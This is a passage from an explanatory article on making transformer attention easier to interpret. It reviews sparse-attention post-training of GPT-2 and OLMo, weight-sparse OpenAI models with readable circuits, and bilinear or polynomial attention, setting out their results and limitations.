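by updating $\theta$ and $\lambda$ in turn. When the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and closing gates takes priority. When the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training concentrates on prediction again. About 100,000 steps into one run the loss jumped, and the pressure towards sparsity eased by itself until the model had recovered. An extra term keeps the sparse model's predictions close to those of the original.

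| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Context length in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Final loss | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Open connections | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

The increases in loss correspond to a rise in perplexity of about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The performance lost to sparsity may be somewhat greater than measured, because the sparse models received extra training and the originals did not.

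The percentages also depend on the length of the text. The causal mask allows 2,080 pairs of tokens in a 64-token text. If the percentage refers to these pairs, the average GPT-2 head keeps about five connections in the whole text, or one for every 14 queries. The average OLMo head keeps about 580 connections in 512 tokens, slightly more than one per query. OLMo's percentage is only twice GPT-2's, but its average head keeps about 16 times as many connections per query.

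Draye and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens, again leaving about 0.4% of the connections open. The sparse model found items hidden in long texts about as reliably as a dense model with the same further training, with accuracies of 0.919 against 0.918 on one test and 0.922 against 0.925 on another. But at that length, 0.4% is an average of about 16 tokens per query in each head. If the percentage stays the same, the number of connections to explain per query grows in proportion to the context length.

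Draye and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and regard contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge. They justify their short contexts by noting that interpretability research usually relies on short, controlled prompts. This is a fair description of the field, but it is unclear whether the method would help with the long documents that current models process.

### Smaller circuits

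A toy model that adds two-digit numbers shows the method's aim. An ordinary transformer with four layers and one head per layer learned the task, but spread its attention over almost all the tokens. When Draye and colleagues trained the same architecture with a penalty on open gates, in the first layer each digit of the answer attended to the digits it depends on, and in the second layer the model attended to the carried digit only when there was one.

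For the language models, they used activation patching to rank heads or single connections by their effect on a task. They then kept the highest-ranked components, froze the others, and counted how many were needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

On a task that requires copying repeated text, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original. The 9 heads showed a clean induction pattern, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Other tasks included the John and Mary sentences, completing date ranges and, for OLMo, finding a function's argument name for its documentation. The sparse models' circuits for these tasks had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

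The figures for connections are less impressive than they look. Across the whole model, sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer connections than the original, and sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer. The circuits shrank much less, which suggests that most of the removed connections contributed little to these tasks. The smaller reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation has become simpler.

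Ranking components one at a time may also exaggerate the size of the original circuits. If heads can substitute for one another, the ranking places important ones too low, and a researcher has to keep many others before reaching them. This could explain some of the gap between 61 and 9.

### The opposite of "large"

Sparse attention also leaves fewer heads to check when a researcher traces an edge in an attribution graph. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and drew ten graphs. They measured how much of an edge passes through one head, or one pair of query and key positions, by recomputing the edge with that component blocked and taking the difference.

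Accounting for 90% of an average edge took 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Skipping closed connections, which contribute exactly nothing, cut the time to calculate each graph from hours to minutes. There are no comparable results for OLMo because training cross-layer transcoders on a model of that size would have taken too much compute.

One of the prompts was *The opposite of "large" is "*, which sparse GPT-2 completes with "small". After pruning, 82 of the graph's 459 features remained, most of them in four groups:

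- features for opposition and comparison, mainly at the word "opposite"
- features for size, mainly at the word "large"
- features that Draye and colleagues label "brackets", although the examples they give all show text inside quotation marks
- the output "small" and a few features that are active just before such words

The size features at "large" have direct edges to "small". In the sparse model, five heads in late layers account for 80% of this connection, compared with more than forty in the original model. The five heads work in parallel, each attending from the last token back to "large" and writing directly to the output position.

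To find out why these heads attend to "large", Draye and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature in the graph affects the heads' queries and keys. Features for quotation marks at the last token affected the queries most, and features for size and opposition affected the keys most. In this account, earlier layers mark "large" as the word whose opposite completes the text, the five heads attend to the marked word, and their OV circuits turn "large" into "small".

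This only partly agrees with the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Kamath and colleagues, though Draye and colleagues write that it agrees. In Claude, the features for "opposite" that affected the answer were on the query side. In the listing for one head in sparse GPT-2, the strongest influences on the query are also features for size and opposition, so it is unclear which side contains the information about opposites. Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation by steering features, whereas Draye and colleagues relied on attributions alone.

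### Which model the explanation describes

An explanation of sparse GPT-2 may not hold for the original GPT-2. On two tasks, the two models shared 40 to 50% of their most important heads. For single connections, agreement between matching heads was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for heads paired at random. Training the sparse model to imitate the original's predictions did not make it attend to the same tokens.

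Draye and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because they never meant to preserve the original circuits, which they consider too spread out to interpret. They write that further training should reorganise the computation. Their method therefore suits a developer who is willing to replace the original model with the sparse one, which is plausible given that OLMo lost little performance. Researchers who want to understand a model already in use still need methods that leave it unchanged, such as sparse replacement layers.

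Closing most connections also doesn't explain why the others are open. Every open gate still depends on a dot product over all the head's dimensions, and the QK matrices are as dense as before. A researcher with five heads to examine instead of forty has less to do, but still has to analyse each one in the same way. Draye and colleagues caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

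### Models with few nonzero weights

Another way to simplify a head is to limit how much it can read about each token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe OpenAI models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they keep only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero, which leaves about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The heads can still attend to any number of tokens.

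The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of components that still performed well, replacing every other component's activation with its average. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same training loss.

Sparse weights also make individual coordinates of a head's queries and keys meaningful. In an ordinary head, applying the same rotation to the queries and keys leaves the attention scores unchanged. Such a rotation would fill a sparse weight matrix with nonzero entries, so training for sparsity determines which coordinates the head uses. Each head in these models has only 16 query and key coordinates, and a circuit often needs just one.

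The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron for its key and the second for its value. Its query at the last token is always the same positive number. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

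A circuit that counts brackets uses the softmax first to compute an average and then to apply a threshold. The correct choice between "]" and "]]" depends on whether the current list is nested. One head has a query close to zero and the same key everywhere, so it attends uniformly and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A head in a later layer uses this average as its query and attends mostly to an attention sink unless the resulting score is higher than the sink's. This threshold separates nested lists from flat ones.

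This explanation predicts that the model will make mistakes. An average falls as the text gets longer, so two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same signal as one among 20. As expected, the unpruned model failed to close long nested lists properly, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment led it to close a flat list twice. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These tests are good evidence for the circuit, because Gao and colleagues predicted the failures from it and then found them in the unpruned model.

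A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, resembles induction. Given the line "current = set()", one head copies the variable's name to the token "set()". When the name appears again, a later head matches it with that copy and retrieves the type. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as only partly interpretable. They chose all three circuits because the circuits looked simple.

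Later work supports some of these findings and questions others. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, unlike in dense models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits compute something different from the full models. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing components with their averages is an imperfect test.

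Weight-sparse training reduces capability much more than sparse post-training does. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than a dense model of comparable ability. They had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect such models to match the most capable ones. One of them writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

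They therefore also tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. A second example worked less well, and they call both preliminary.

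### Attention without the softmax

Some researchers have removed the softmax altogether. Those who do so for the sake of interpretability usually put a polynomial in its place, which lets them analyse the layer with ordinary algebra. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use bilinear attention, in which a head computes two sets of scores with separate matrices and multiplies them:

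$$P_{ij} = \big(x_i^{T} W^{L}_{QK}\, x_j\big)\big(x_i^{T} W^{R}_{QK}\, x_j\big), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} P_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Each weight $P_{ij}$ now depends only on the two tokens it connects, so features at those two positions can explain it exactly. However, with 50 active features at each position, the two brackets multiply out to 6.25 million terms, so an exact explanation can still be very long.

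Bilinear attention patterns tend to be denser than those of softmax, with weights that can be negative but are rarely zero. Polynomials also make it hard to ignore tokens. *HLA* (2026) illustrates this by approximating the exponential with the polynomial $1 + s + s^2/2$. Softmax gives a token with a score of −6 about 8,000 times less weight than one with a score of 3, but the polynomial gives it 1.5 times more. Similarly, bilinear attention multiplies two scores, so two scores of −6 give 36, while two scores of 3 give 9. A bilinear head can ignore a token only if at least one of the token's two scores is close to zero.

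Bilinear attention is most useful when the MLP layers are bilinear too, because the weights then define one large polynomial and researchers can compare two models without running either on any text. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a similarity measure that equals 1 only if one model's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. They applied it to 101 stages in the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, and found sharp transitions that other measures blurred. They acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting that a model has changed than at showing which components are responsible.

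Changing only the attention layers may not be enough. *Reading Why* (2026) tests a small polynomial model designed to show exactly how much each word contributes to an answer. These contributions became less reliable when GeLU MLP layers replaced the polynomial ones, even though the attention stayed polynomial. A version with softmax attention was 13 percentage points less accurate, but the paper warns against drawing conclusions about softmax from this result, because that version lacked layer normalisation and trained poorly.

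The best estimate of the performance penalty for language models comes from *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026). Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text. The one with bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers needed about 4% more data than a standard transformer to reach the same loss, and almost all of this increase came from the attention layers.

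The comparison is rough. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that both kinds run equally fast, although the available software was faster for softmax. But the training settings favoured softmax. Allowing for these differences, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. The models also normalise their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so the exact algebra does not fully cover them.

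Even a 15% penalty would be tiny compared with the penalty for sparse weights. But researchers have done little so far to show that bilinear attention is easier to understand in practice. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) lists only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability, and language tasks remain hard to reverse-engineer even in small bilinear models. The most readable attention circuits so far come from Gao and colleagues' models, which keep the softmax and restrict what each head can read.
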